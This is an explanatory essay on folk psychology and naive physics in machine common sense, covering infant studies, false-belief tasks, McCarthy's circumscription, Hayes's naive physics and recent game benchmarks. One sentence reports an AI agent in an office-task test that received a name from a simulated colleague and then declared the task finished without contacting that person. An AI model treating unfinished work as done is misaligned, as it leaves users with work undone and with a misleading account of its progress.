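# Folk psychology and naive physics in machine common sense: what an AI must model about people and the physical world

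## What folk psychology and naive physics are

Someone who watches a woman reach for a cup of coffee near the edge of a table can predict a good deal about the next few seconds. Some predictions are about the cup. It will stay put as long as enough of its base rests on the table, and her fingers will not pass through it. If her sleeve pushes it over the edge, it will fall and the coffee will spread across the floor. Other predictions are about the woman. She wants coffee and believes there is some in the cup, and if she has noticed how close it is to the edge, she will move her arm carefully. If she is looking at her phone, the onlooker may guess that she has not noticed and call out. The cup is in the same place whether or not she has noticed, so the decision to call out depends on a guess about what she knows.

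Predictions about the woman belong to folk psychology, people's ordinary way of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions. Predictions about the cup belong to naive physics, a set of untaught expectations about how everyday objects and materials behave. Psychologists usually call it "intuitive physics", and Ullman (2026), in *Intuitive Physics*, describes it as a major pillar of common-sense reasoning that lets people judge quickly, without training, how things will fall, slide, ooze and drape. Common sense here means the everyday knowledge and reasoning that nearly all adults share. Folk psychology and naive physics are two of its main parts, though it also includes other capacities, such as a sense of time and of quantity.

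A related term is theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others and use them to predict behaviour. The theory-of-mind entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of seeing a woman search through her purse and thinking that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and believes it is in there.

### Infants and impossible events

Researchers cannot ask babies what they expect an object to do, so many claims about early naive physics rest on the violation-of-expectation test, which compares how long infants look at a possible event and at a closely matched impossible one. If infants look longer at the impossible event, the experimenter infers that they expected something else. Researchers also use the test on video-predicting networks, with a measure of prediction error in place of looking time.

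The best-known version comes from *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985), which challenged a claim by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Piaget had noticed that infants younger than about nine months do not lift a cloth to get a toy hidden under it, and he concluded that for them the hidden toy no longer exists. Baillargeon and colleagues suspected that such infants might simply be unable to combine two actions, lifting and then grasping, so they wanted a test in which the infant only had to look.

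The infant sat on a parent's lap, facing a wooden screen hinged to the floor like a drawbridge. The screen swung back and forth through 180 degrees until the infant's looking time had dropped by at least half, a decline psychologists call habituation. The experimenters then stood a yellow box behind the screen. In both test events, the screen rose and hid the box. In the possible event, it stopped against the box at 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees, then returned to reveal the box intact. The experimenters created this illusion with a one-way mirror and a second, identical screen with no box behind it. Observers who could not see the stage timed the infant's gaze.

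After the habituation phase, the full swing was familiar and the shortened swing was new, so an infant who had lost track of the box should have looked longer at the possible event. The 21 infants, who averaged a little under five and a half months old, instead looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of trials. In a control experiment with 22 other infants, the box stood to one side, out of the screen's path, and the overall preference disappeared. Only the infants who saw the full swing first looked longer at it, and only on the first pair. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds expect a hidden object to go on existing where it was (object permanence) and expect one solid object not to pass through another (solidity). Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, later found the same preference at four and a half months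 and in some infants a month younger.

Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe another test of solidity, in which a ball rolls behind a screen towards a wall. Infants look longer if the screen then lifts to reveal the ball at rest on the far side of the wall. To test expectations about support, experimenters hold a box in various positions on or near a platform and let go. At three months, infants already expect a box released in midair to fall. They start to take account of how weight is distributed in an L-shaped box only at about twelve and a half months; before that, they treat it as stable whenever half or more of its bottom surface lies on the platform. Researchers also use looking time to study expectations about agents. Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024) note in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* that infants look longer when an agent switches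 goals or takes an inefficient route, and adults rate many of the same events as surprising.

Researchers dispute whether longer looking reveals knowledge. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, reran the drawbridge test with 36 infants but habituated them to different events: the screen swinging fully with no block, stopping at a block, or apparently passing through it. They concluded that preferences for new and familiar sights explained the looking times, without any need to assume a belief about hidden blocks. Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, urges psychologists to abandon the method. Paulus argues that a staged event has far more features than any control condition can cover, and that experimenters have to assume which of them the infant is attending to.

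The best quantitative evidence on this dispute comes from *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 76 studies with 1,899 infants between three and twelve months old. Within the same studies, it measured the effect of violated expectation as looking time at the unexpected event minus looking time at the expected one, and the effect of visual novelty alone as looking time at the expected event minus looking time at the last habituation trial. The two effects were about the same size, at 2.1 and 1.7 seconds, or 0.29 and 0.24 in standardised units. But different factors predicted them, which would not be expected if violated expectation were only visual novelty. Habituation predicted a larger response to visual novelty but not to unexpected events, and the response to unexpected events was smaller in older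 infants. One of two checks found signs of publication bias in the expectation effect, so its true size may be smaller. The results count against the simplest form of the sceptical view, but they don't settle exactly what infants expect in any one experiment, which researchers still have to establish with that experiment's controls.

In *Predicting the outcomes of physical events*, Hood turned the solidity and support tests into search tasks. Two-year-olds, however, did not show the knowledge that looking times had seemed to reveal in four-month-olds. Whatever the younger infants have, toddlers cannot yet reliably use it to decide where to search.

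### The false-belief task

To test whether a child attributes beliefs to others, an experimenter needs a case in which someone else's belief is false. Bloom and German (2000) explain why. Suppose A knows the chocolate is in the basket and sees B looking for food. A can predict that B will try the basket just from knowing where the chocolate is, without considering B's mind.

The false-belief task tests whether one can predict what someone will do when that person believes something untrue. *Beliefs about beliefs* (Wimmer and Perner, 1983) made famous a story in which a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. Children are then asked where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. Each child heard two such stories. None of the three- to four-year-olds correctly pointed to the original place both times,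 compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Poor memory explains little of this, since the four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the original place in only about a fifth of cases.

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, adapted the puppet play into what is now the standard version. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it, and Sally returns. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. Control questions about where the marble was at first and where it is now identify children who haven't followed the story. The study compared autistic children with normally developing children and children with Down's syndrome. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, report that autistic children often fail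 such tasks even when they reason competently about physical events, while children with Down's syndrome of equivalent mental age often pass. This is some evidence that a child can have trouble with folk psychology but not with naive physics. Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues pursued this idea in *Studies of Theory of Mind* by writing separate tests of the two for children with Asperger syndrome.

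Wellman and colleagues also pooled 178 false-belief studies to see whether the age trend was real. At 30 months children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time, and at 44 months they were right half the time. Nearly all the tasks offered two options, so chance was 50%. The youngest children scored well below that because they usually said that Maxi would go where the chocolate really was, rather than guessing. The odds of a correct answer nearly tripled with each year of age. Some changes to the story helped children of all ages about equally. For example, the estimated success rate at 44 months rose from 50% to 66% when someone moved the chocolate expressly to trick Maxi. None of these changes lifted the youngest children above chance. Whether Maxi was a doll, a drawing or a real person made no difference.

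Children who pass the false-belief test may not understand false beliefs. Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs* describes a study in which researchers added a third, empty location to the story. Four- and five-year-olds then split evenly between the two empty locations. The researchers attribute this to a cruder rule: Maxi did not see the move, so he does not know, and people who do not know get it wrong. This rule gives the correct answer by elimination when there are two locations, but not when there are three. A child who understood what Maxi believed would have had no reason to choose the added location.

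In a 2005 looking-time study, however, 15-month-olds watched an actor reach into one of two boxes after a toy had moved, either with or without the actor seeing it, and the experimenters concluded that the infants understood false belief. Paulus objects that the toy, a slice of watermelon, moved between the boxes by itself, which might have held the infants' attention more than the actor's beliefs did. According to the encyclopedia entry, most researchers still think theory of mind develops in the preschool years.

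### Theory, simulation and core knowledge

On one view, an adult's folk psychology and naive physics consist of a tacit theory, an unspoken body of general principles from which particular predictions follow. The central principle about people is that they do what they believe will get them what they want. Wellman and colleagues interpret the preschool change in these terms, though they admit that it is contested whether everyday psychology deserves the word "theory". In their account, younger children understand that people want things, and older children also understand that people represent the world in ways that may be false.

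Philosophers such as Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman proposed in the 1980s that people simulate other minds instead of applying such principles. To predict what Maxi will do, a person imagines having left the chocolate in the cupboard and having seen nothing since, decides what to do on that basis, and attributes the decision to Maxi. On this account, a child who answers "the drawer" has failed to set aside their own knowledge. But if simulation starts from easy access to one's own mind, children should find it easier to identify their own past false beliefs than other people's. Wellman and colleagues compared 117 conditions that asked about the child's own earlier belief ("Before you looked inside, what did you think was in the box?") with 118 matched conditions about someone else's, and found no difference. A defender of simulation can reply that recalling a past belief is not the same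 as introspecting a present one, so the finding challenges the account but hardly refutes it. In naive physics, "simulation" instead means running an internal model of objects forward in time.

Core knowledge is a thesis about origins, so it is compatible with either view of how the adult capacity works. Its supporters hold that infants begin with a few expectations about objects, quantities and social agents. Stahl and Feigenson (2017), in *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children*, point out that some of these appear in newborns. The thesis has extra appeal for folk psychology because nobody can see a mental state. Leslie (1994) asks how preschool children manage to learn about mental states at all, and Leslie and Frith defend the proposal that part of the basis is innate. The case for innate knowledge of physical support is weaker. Three-month-olds have already watched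 many things fall, and their judgements about whether a box is supported improve slowly over the following year, which looks like learning. Ullman treats it as unsettled how far physical principles are innate.

### Correct answers and human answers

Naive physics can be wrong. A ball rolling out of a spiral tube travels in a straight line, but many people, including physics students, draw it continuing on a curve when shown a sketch of the tube. Dropped objects keep the forward speed of whatever was carrying them, though many people think they fall straight down. If someone walking at 1.4 metres per second drops a ball from a height of one metre, it lands about 60 centimetres ahead of the point of release. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Alfonso Caramazza took such errors as signs of a tacit theory resembling the pre-Newtonian doctrine of impetus, which held that a moving object carries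 an internal push that can be curved or can run out.

Yet Ullman reports that these systematic mistakes are "largely absent" when experimenters test people with realistically moving scenes instead of sketches and vignettes. This makes it hard to argue that people apply a single false theory everywhere. There may also be no single answer to what people expect a dropped ball to do, since a drawing and a moving scene can bring out different expectations in the same person.

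A machine that models the physical world may therefore be built to predict what will happen or what people expect to happen. A robot catching the ball needs the ball's actual path, while a system judging whether a bystander will step out of the way needs the path the bystander expects, even if the bystander is wrong. Ullman finds both aims among AI researchers. Some try to build physical reasoning that resembles human reasoning, and others accept any method that scores well on a benchmark.

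The gap between what people expect and what happens is harder to see in folk psychology, because Maxi is fictional and the right answer is simply the one that competent adults give. Real people sometimes act differently from how those who know them well expected, just as the ball's actual path differs from the expected one. A wrong answer can also be a human one. A model that predicted Maxi would look in the drawer would be wrong about Maxi but would match a typical three-year-old. Model-human fit is how closely a model's pattern of answers follows the pattern of human answers to the same items, whether or not those answers are correct. To measure it, a researcher has to collect people's answers, including their errors, because an answer key contains only the correct ones.

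## Why a machine that acts is said to need both

Suppose someone asks a household robot to clear a table while one person is still eating. The empty plates are easy, but a full glass of water and the diner are harder because the robot has to predict how each will respond to its actions. Here are some of the things it must expect and the mistakes it will make if it doesn't.

| What the robot must expect | Mistake if it does not |
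|---|---|
| Water pours out of a glass that tilts or stops suddenly | It carries the glass like an empty one and spills the water |
| A glass standing on a cloth moves with the cloth | It pulls at the cloth and topples the glass |
| A glass hidden behind a jug is still there | It reaches round the jug and knocks the glass over |
| The diner may want the rest of her food even though she has put down her fork | It takes her plate in the middle of the meal |
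| A diner who gets up to answer the door means to come back | It clears her place while she is away |
| She believes her glass is where she last saw it | It shifts the glass, and she knocks it over when she reaches out without looking |

The expectations about the glass belong to naive physics, and those about the diner belong to folk psychology. A robot with only naive physics could carry a plate of food without spilling it, but might take the plate away before the diner had finished eating.

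An engineer could write a rule against each of these six mistakes, so the list alone does not show that the robot needs general knowledge. The case for general knowledge depends on reasons to think that, however many such rules engineers write, the robot will still meet situations they don't cover.

### Conditions that nobody can list

In November 1958 the computer scientist John McCarthy gave a talk in England called "Programs with common sense", published the next year. He proposed a program named the advice taker, which he and Minsky describe in a progress report as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. The user would tell it facts, and it would deduce what to do. In McCarthy's example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. From facts about the desk, the house, the car and the county, the program should conclude that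 the first step is to walk to the car.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected in the discussion that this conclusion did not follow, because a taxi might be cheaper or the traveller might cancel the flight. He also asked how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the relevant ones. McCarthy answered that he had meant the example only as a way to think about the kinds of reasoning involved.

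A related difficulty is the qualification problem, which is that no one can list every condition an action needs to succeed. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) illustrates it with a rowboat. To cross a river in one, you need oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Someone can always think of another requirement. The same is true of clearing a plate. The diner must have finished with it, it must not be stuck to the cloth, and nobody can have left a ring on it.

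McCarthy's remedy was a formal way of jumping to conclusions. The programmer writes that a plate can be cleared unless something prevents it, and the program then conjectures that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. Let $P(x)$ mean "x prevents clearing the plate", and let $A(P)$ be everything the program knows about such obstacles. Circumscribing $P$ adds the following schema, in which $\Phi$ can be any candidate description of the obstacles:

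$$A(\Phi) \land \forall x\,(\Phi(x) \rightarrow P(x)) \;\rightarrow\; \forall x\,(P(x) \rightarrow \Phi(x))$$

In words, if $\Phi$ fits the known facts and covers nothing that $P$ does not, then $P$ covers nothing that $\Phi$ does not. The obstacles are therefore as few as the facts allow. When the facts imply no obstacle, a $\Phi$ that is true of nothing fits them, so it follows that nothing prevents clearing the plate. If the program then learns that the diner is still eating, and that this is an obstacle, the empty $\Phi$ no longer fits the facts and the conclusion no longer follows. Reasoning is called non-monotonic when a new premise can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

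Some of McCarthy's contemporaries suggested using probabilities instead, since most obstacles are unlikely. He replied that people settle on the normal interpretation of a situation before they think of the unusual possibilities, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to.

With circumscription, the robot does not have to check endlessly for obstacles, but it can find only those that its facts imply. McCarthy acknowledges that the conclusion is correct only if one has taken all the relevant facts into account. A robot that knew nothing about appetite would conclude that nothing prevented it from taking the plate. It needs knowledge general enough to generate exceptions as they come up. The principle that liquid runs out of a tilted container covers the water glass, the soup bowl and the flower vase without a rule for each. This generality is the best reason to move from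 lists of conditions to naive physics and folk psychology, though a robot that has both may still miss some obstacles, as people do.

### Ambiguity and unfamiliar situations

Before the robot can reason about the table, it must work out what it is seeing and what the request means. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that neither is possible from the words or the image alone. They take their linguistic example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In "The city council refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", the word "they" means the council. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader has to know something about what councils and demonstrators tend to want.

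Their visual example is a photograph of the cook Julia Child's kitchen. Viewers recognise the top of a chair on the far side of the table because it matches a chair on the near side. They also infer things the picture does not show, such as a table under the yellow tablecloth and a hot-water knob behind the dish rack. The household robot faces both problems. "Clear the table" does not normally include the tablecloth, and a fork on a plate may mean that the diner has finished or is talking.

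The argument establishes that the robot needs information from outside the sentence and the image, but not what form that information must take. Davis and Marcus considered one alternative, statistics about which words occur together, and called it a proxy for common sense. In June 2015, when translating into German, Google Translate chose the correct verb for "working" in "The telephone is working", but in "The telephone on the desk is working" it chose the verb for labouring. This error is good evidence against relying on the statistics of neighbouring words, but much weaker evidence against systems that learn from longer stretches of text.

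Any system that learns from data has to handle cases that are not in the data. Davis and Marcus describe a "long tail", in which a few kinds of case are very common and a vast number are each very rare. The phrase "moldy blueberry soda" is easy to understand, yet a Google search in 2015 found no instance of it. They conjecture that this pattern runs throughout everyday knowledge. A robot waiter should not pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach in it, but texts seldom mention this fact and a robot will seldom need it. They add that the robot would presumably infer the fact when needed rather than store it.

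A diner might drop a contact lens into her water glass. Records of a million dinners might not include such an event. Someone who knows that the lens will stay in the water and that she will want it back will not pour the water down the sink.

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) draws a similar contrast. Machines that beat human experts at games have used more playing data than any expert could acquire in a lifetime, while people have to deal with problems they have never thought about before. To study how people do this, the researchers assembled 121 new games and asked participants to reason about them before playing any. But a new problem can consist entirely of familiar parts, which weakens the argument from novelty. Whether a trained network can recombine those parts has to be tested.

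### Learning from a few minutes of experience

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) argues that people learn new tasks quickly because they start with what it calls "start-up software", in particular intuitive physics and intuitive psychology (another name for folk psychology). In a new task, objects still behave as they did before and people still pursue goals. The US defence research agency DARPA later built its Machine Common Sense programme on a similar premise.

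The main example in "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding birds and bears. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), an influential game-playing program from 2015, learned the game from raw pixels by adjusting a neural network to raise its score. After about 924 hours of play, it scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer scored after about two hours of practice. An improved version reached 83% of the professional's score, but after two hours of play it scored below 3.5%, compared with about 1.5% for random moves. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and practised for no more than 20 minutes, and each then had a session that beat the professional's average.

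Lake and colleagues suggest how the two kinds of knowledge help. A viewer who sees an expert steer away from the birds can infer that the expert believes they are dangerous, without losing a life to one. A person can also take up a new goal at once, such as beating a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them, while the network would have to train again. Similarly, a robot that watched its owner walk round the diner with a stack of plates could learn from that one demonstration not to clear her place yet.

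One of the paper's reviewers objected that the comparison was unfair, because the human player brings years of experience and the DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agree and say that this is their point. They take no position on whether the start-up knowledge is innate or learned. The Frostbite experiment supports the claim that fast learning needs prior knowledge, but it cannot show how much of the human advantage comes from naive physics and folk psychology. The players also knew what a video game is, what an igloo looks like and that games usually reward collecting things.

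### Robots that react and machines that win

The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the idea of a machine that consults a store of knowledge before it acts. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, describes mobile robots that operated without supervision in ordinary offices and had no central model of the world. Each robot ran several processes in parallel, each linking perception directly to action. Brooks objected to the assumption that a machine needs an objective model containing separate entities that it identifies and tracks over time, though according to *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, he later remarked that critics often took him to advocate no representation at all.

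This objection is serious in the dinner table example, because a robot that can look again has less need to remember and predict. The robot could level the glass whenever the water nears the rim and withdraw its gripper whenever a hand approaches. Neither reflex requires a theory of liquids or desires, and both keep working in situations that no designer foresaw.

Looking again does not help, though, when the mistake is irreversible or the relevant fact is out of sight. By the time the robot sees water on the diner's lap, it is too late to react. And if she has gone to answer the door, the robot cannot see that she intends to come back. A designer can add a cue, so that the robot leaves the plate if there is a napkin on the chair. Lake and colleagues explain why such cues multiply. Suppose one agent blocks another's path to a box. A system relying on a simple cue would classify the blocker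 as hostile. But if the box contains something harmful and the other agent does not know it, the blocker is helping. If the other agent knows and wants it anyway, the blocker is being paternalistic. Each change in what someone knows or wants requires another exception, while a model that represents beliefs and goals handles all of them. So Brooks's approach suits the parts of the task where the robot can observe what it needs in time to act, and the case for a model is strongest for the rest.

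Others point to machines that outperform people without being known to think as people do. *Learning to Play* (2026) observes that programs for combinatorial board games such as Go have surpassed the human level, although nobody knows how similar their thought processes are to ours. This is strong evidence against the idea that high achievement always requires human-like thought. It is less relevant to the dinner-table case, because a Go program receives complete rules, sees the whole board and has one fixed goal. The arguments from unstated conditions and ambiguity concern matters that the rules of Go settle in advance.

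### Whether scale supplies common sense

A more recent objection is that although a machine needs everyday knowledge, nobody has to design it in, because a large enough network will learn common sense from text and video. Davis and Marcus dispute this in *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, written around the turn of 2024–25, when OpenAI's video generator Sora had just become publicly available. They quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who had said that Sora "understands 3D physical reality" and that the basic challenge of robotics might therefore be solved. As counterevidence, they cite Sora's faulty videos of people blowing out candles and tearing paper, and a language model whose answer suggested that an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the earth.

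They also predicted that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, would not work well until there was major progress in common sense, which might require researchers to completely revise their approach to AI. As evidence, they cited a test of 175 office tasks on which the best model, Claude 3.5, succeeded 24% of the time. Some failures were social. For example, one agent asked a simulated colleague whom to meet next, received a name, and then considered the task finished without contacting that person.

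Results from 2026 on ARC-AGI-3 bear on the forecast. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that give players no rules, list of objects or stated goal. Agents are scored on how many actions they take compared with people playing the game for the first time, and 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as those people. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score on the semi-private games rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. The July score was achieved by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a special test setup, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

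Part of the earlier weakness came from how researchers ran the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the tripled scores to letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history. Zeng and colleagues went further and made models play "like physicists". The model decides which parts of the grid are objects, writes a program for how each action changes them, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. Some of this gain, but far from all of it, came from rerunning the weaker games at a higher reasoning setting and keeping the better result. The model could already build an explicit account of objects and mechanisms, and it did far better when the setup required one. This supports Lake and colleagues' emphasis on model-building,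 even though a large trained network built the models here.

In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested the argument from fast learning more directly. They gave eight language models trained to reason step by step the same unfamiliar video games that 32 people had learned in a brain scanner. The researchers replaced the objects' names with colours, so players had to discover what each object did. They counted the steps each player took before first winning a level, and measured how far each system's distribution of counts was from the human one. The distance was 0.28 for the most human-like model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, and more than 3 for two systems that learned each game from scratch by reinforcement, as the DQN had. People solved 75% of levels, and the best language model solved 65%.

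Joshua Tenenbaum is an author of both this paper and the 2016 one. The two are consistent, since the language models started with vast prior knowledge and needed few steps, as the start-up argument would predict. The newer study also shows that such knowledge can come from general training, without a designer building in a physics or a psychology. However, the models received each object's colour and position as text, so they did not have to pick objects out of an image, and their instructions included hints about how such games work.

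The forecast by Davis and Marcus therefore now looks wrong in one respect. Agents have become much better at working out unstated rules, and large trained networks, the approach Davis and Marcus thought might need wholesale revision, are still central to those agents. Davis and Marcus could answer that this improvement is the progress in common sense they were asking for. They could also point out that a grid of coloured squares involves no physical objects or people. Testing their doubts about household robots requires evidence from video, from tests about people and from robots themselves.

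### Needing the predictions without the human method

None of this shows that a machine must make predictions the way people do, and the best-known advocates of common sense do not claim that it must. Davis and Marcus wrote in 2015 that intelligent machines "need not replicate human techniques", though they thought human common sense was a good place to start. Lake and colleagues call AI that takes nothing from human cognition "perfectly reasonable and useful", and say that their article has little bearing on it. They describe what a machine needs in order to learn and think like a person, which is a narrower claim than the one people often cite them for.

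Two very different systems in the video-game study performed nearly equally well. One, a program with a hand-written vocabulary of game rules, worked out the most probable rules from what it saw and planned by simulating them. It solved 64% of its levels, and the other system, the best language model, solved 65%. Systems with different origins can still work in partly similar ways. Botos and colleagues found that the language models' internal states predicted players' brain activity about ten times as well as the reinforcement learners' did.

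The robot at the table therefore has to predict that the water will spill, and it may do this with a fluid simulation, a trained network or a rule about keeping glasses level. It also has to predict that the diner will reach for her glass where she last saw it. It can do so without sharing her belief about where the glass is, since it has recorded that the glass has moved. A separate argument for human-like methods is that people may find a machine easier to predict if its predictions match theirs.

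## Naive physics written as logic and qualitative equations

One way to get a machine to predict what will happen to spills and glasses is to write people's everyday expectations as formal sentences from which conclusions follow. McCarthy had proposed this for common sense in general. In his 1978 paper "Naive Physics Manifesto", Patrick Hayes, a computer scientist at the University of Essex, proposed a large project to do it for the physical world. He coined the term "naive physics" for the project. According to *Naive Physics*, a history of qualitative reasoning, the aim was to describe the world as most people think of it, not as physicists do.

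Hayes left Newtonian physics out of his naive physics, which he called pre-Galilean. A theory like this aims to match human judgement, including some of its mistakes. Hayes recalled the shock of learning Newton's laws of motion at age 11. He chose not to distinguish mass from volume because he thought the distinction too sophisticated. The philosopher Daniel Dennett remarked that siphons would be impossible in such a theory of liquids, since ordinary people find them counterintuitive.

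### What the manifesto asked for

Hayes wanted one formal theory that covered the whole range of everyday physical phenomena in reasonable detail. He also wanted it to be dense, with many facts for each concept, because a symbol in a logical theory has only as much meaning as the axioms give it. Suppose the only axiom about "Inside" is that if a coin is inside a purse and the purse is inside a bag, then the coin is inside the bag. "Inside" could then just as well mean "lighter than" or "older than", which follow the same pattern. Further axioms, such as that things inside a closed box move with the box, rule out these readings.

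Hayes expected the concepts to fall into clusters, with many axioms linking the concepts in each one. His examples included support, measuring scales, inside and outside, and liquids. He proposed that a committee divide the clusters among its members and meet occasionally to fit the results together. He wanted programming to begin only when the theory was largely complete, because he feared that programmers would simplify the theory to make their programs run and then take a working program as proof that its knowledge was right.

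The committee never met. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, Marcus's co-author on the work described earlier, could think of no more than about a dozen AI researchers, including himself, who had done this kind of work by 1998.

Hayes's manifesto proposed using logic to describe what a system knows about the physical world, though many readers saw pages of formulas and assumed that he wanted robots to think by proving theorems. Davis (2017), in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, separates three claims that someone might make for a logical theory. The strongest is that an AI system can work by running a theorem prover on the theory's sentences. A weaker claim is that the system uses the same concepts but may reason with them in some other way. The weakest, which matches Hayes's proposal, is that the theory describes what the system knows, even if nothing inside the system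 resembles the theory. For example, mathematicians use axioms about real numbers to show that a program for solving differential equations numerically is correct, although the program contains none of those axioms. Similarly, a trained network that predicted spills correctly could fit a naive physics theory even if it contained none of the theory's formulas.

McCarthy agreed with the manifesto's general direction but doubted that density was the right criterion. He pointed out that facts have no well-defined count, because a single formula may contain two. "The cup is full if and only if the light is on", for example, combines two if-then statements. He preferred to ask whether the desired conclusions follow from reasonable axioms, by proofs that read like tidied informal reasoning. He also wanted a stock of challenge problems, and suspected that the lack of any test of success was keeping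 people out of the field.

### Histories and the frame problem

In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes described change as a series of situations, each a snapshot of the whole world at one instant, with actions leading from one to the next. If a household robot carries a plate to the sink, an axiom about carrying gives the plate's new position. But the axiom does not imply that the glass is still on the table, that the cloth is still white or that the door is still shut, because those were facts about the previous situation. The programmer can add an axiom for each, such as "carrying a plate does not change the colour of a cloth". With 100 kinds of action and 500 properties, there could be 50,000 pairs, and in nearly all of them the action does not affect the property. The frame problem is how to represent what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all.

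Hayes proposed replacing snapshots with histories. A history is a piece of space-time bounded in both space and time. The glass's stay on the table is one history, which begins when someone puts the glass down and ends when someone picks it up. The plate's trip to the sink is another, shaped like a tube running through the kitchen. If things can affect each other only where their histories meet, and these two never meet, then the trip has not affected the glass, and no axiom about plates and glasses is needed to show this. Histories also make it easier to describe several things happening at once, which situations handled badly, as McCarthy conceded.

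McCarthy doubted that the effects of an event stay where the event is. He noted that the Hiroshima bomb exploded at 2,500 feet but had consequences elsewhere. Hayes could reply that the history of the explosion includes the blast and everything it reached, but then the robot has to know how far each history extends before it can tell that two of them never meet, and this is often what it was trying to predict. If the plate slips on the way to the sink, its history may include the glass after all. Histories replace a long list of non-effects with a question about geometry. This is progress when little is moving, but the robot still has to predict what will happen.

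### Fifteen states of liquid

Hayes worked out the cluster on liquids in the most depth. Liquids are awkward for logic because they do not come in separate objects. If someone tops up a half-full cup of coffee, for example, it is unclear whether the cup still holds the same coffee. Davis (2006), in *Physical reasoning*, describes several ways to avoid this puzzle and credits them to Hayes. One is to follow a place, such as the inside of the cup, and record how much liquid it holds and how much flows across its boundary. Another is to follow a particular quantity of liquid wherever it goes, even if it splits into separate puddles. The first is better for working out whether the cup is full, and the second for working out where spilled coffee went.

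Hayes then classified the possible states of a liquid. It may be in bulk or divided into drops. It may lie on a surface, occupy a space such as a cup or a valley, or have no support. It may also be still, moving lazily or moving with energy. Not every combination occurs, and Hayes arrived at 15 states, including a wet surface, a falling column, a river in its channel, dew, mist and spray. Any quantity of liquid, followed over any period, can be divided into histories, each in one of these states.

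When a sleeve pushes a cup of coffee off a table, the coffee is first contained, then falls, then wets the floor. The axioms were meant to describe how one history can join another. Liquid must flow down through the bottom face of a falling history, so there must be another history below to receive it. A pool must touch something solid on every side except its horizontal top, so coffee on a flat table with no rim cannot remain a pool and must be in some other state, such as a wet surface. A robot could reach this conclusion without knowing the coffee's volume or the table's height.

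No one, including Hayes, completed the axioms. According to Davis, the main reason is that a useful theory needed a much stronger language for describing space than Hayes had envisioned. For instance, to establish that a pool touches something solid on every side, the theory has to represent surfaces, directions and gaps.

### From clusters to microworlds

Davis thought the goal itself was part of the difficulty. Hayes wanted to record what people believe about the physical world, which is hard to find out. People may accept a claim only after being questioned about it, and may hold beliefs that contradict each other. The most convenient subjects are the researchers themselves, who have studied too much physics to be typical. Hayes told Davis of a two-hour debate over whether a picture hanging on the wall of a room is in the room.

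Davis proposed to judge a theory by whether it implies the answers that people find obvious, even if its premises are not naive. For example, a child could learn as a separate fact that the thinner you roll the dough, the more cookies you get. But this also follows from two general facts: rolling does not change the volume of the dough, and volume is area multiplied by average thickness. Halving the thickness therefore doubles the area from which to cut cookies. Someone following Hayes would have to decide whether "volume" and "average" are part of naive physics or are learned at school, while Davis could use them either way. The same principles explain why a can of paint covers a small wall more thickly than a large one.

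He recommended microworlds in place of clusters. A microworld is a small, idealised world with exact rules, such as one in which rigid objects move continuously and never overlap. Unlike a cluster, which is a fragment of one big theory, a microworld is complete in itself and may conflict with other microworlds. The researcher first defines the world and then writes axioms that are true in it, which makes contradictions easier to avoid.

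This also affects whether a theory includes people's mistakes. Some people expect a ball that leaves a curved tube to keep curving. Hayes's theory should presumably include that belief, since it was meant to model a naive reasoner. Davis aims more at correct answers to questions that people find easy, so he leaves that belief out but keeps approximations that usually work, such as the belief that a moving object stops unless something pushes it.

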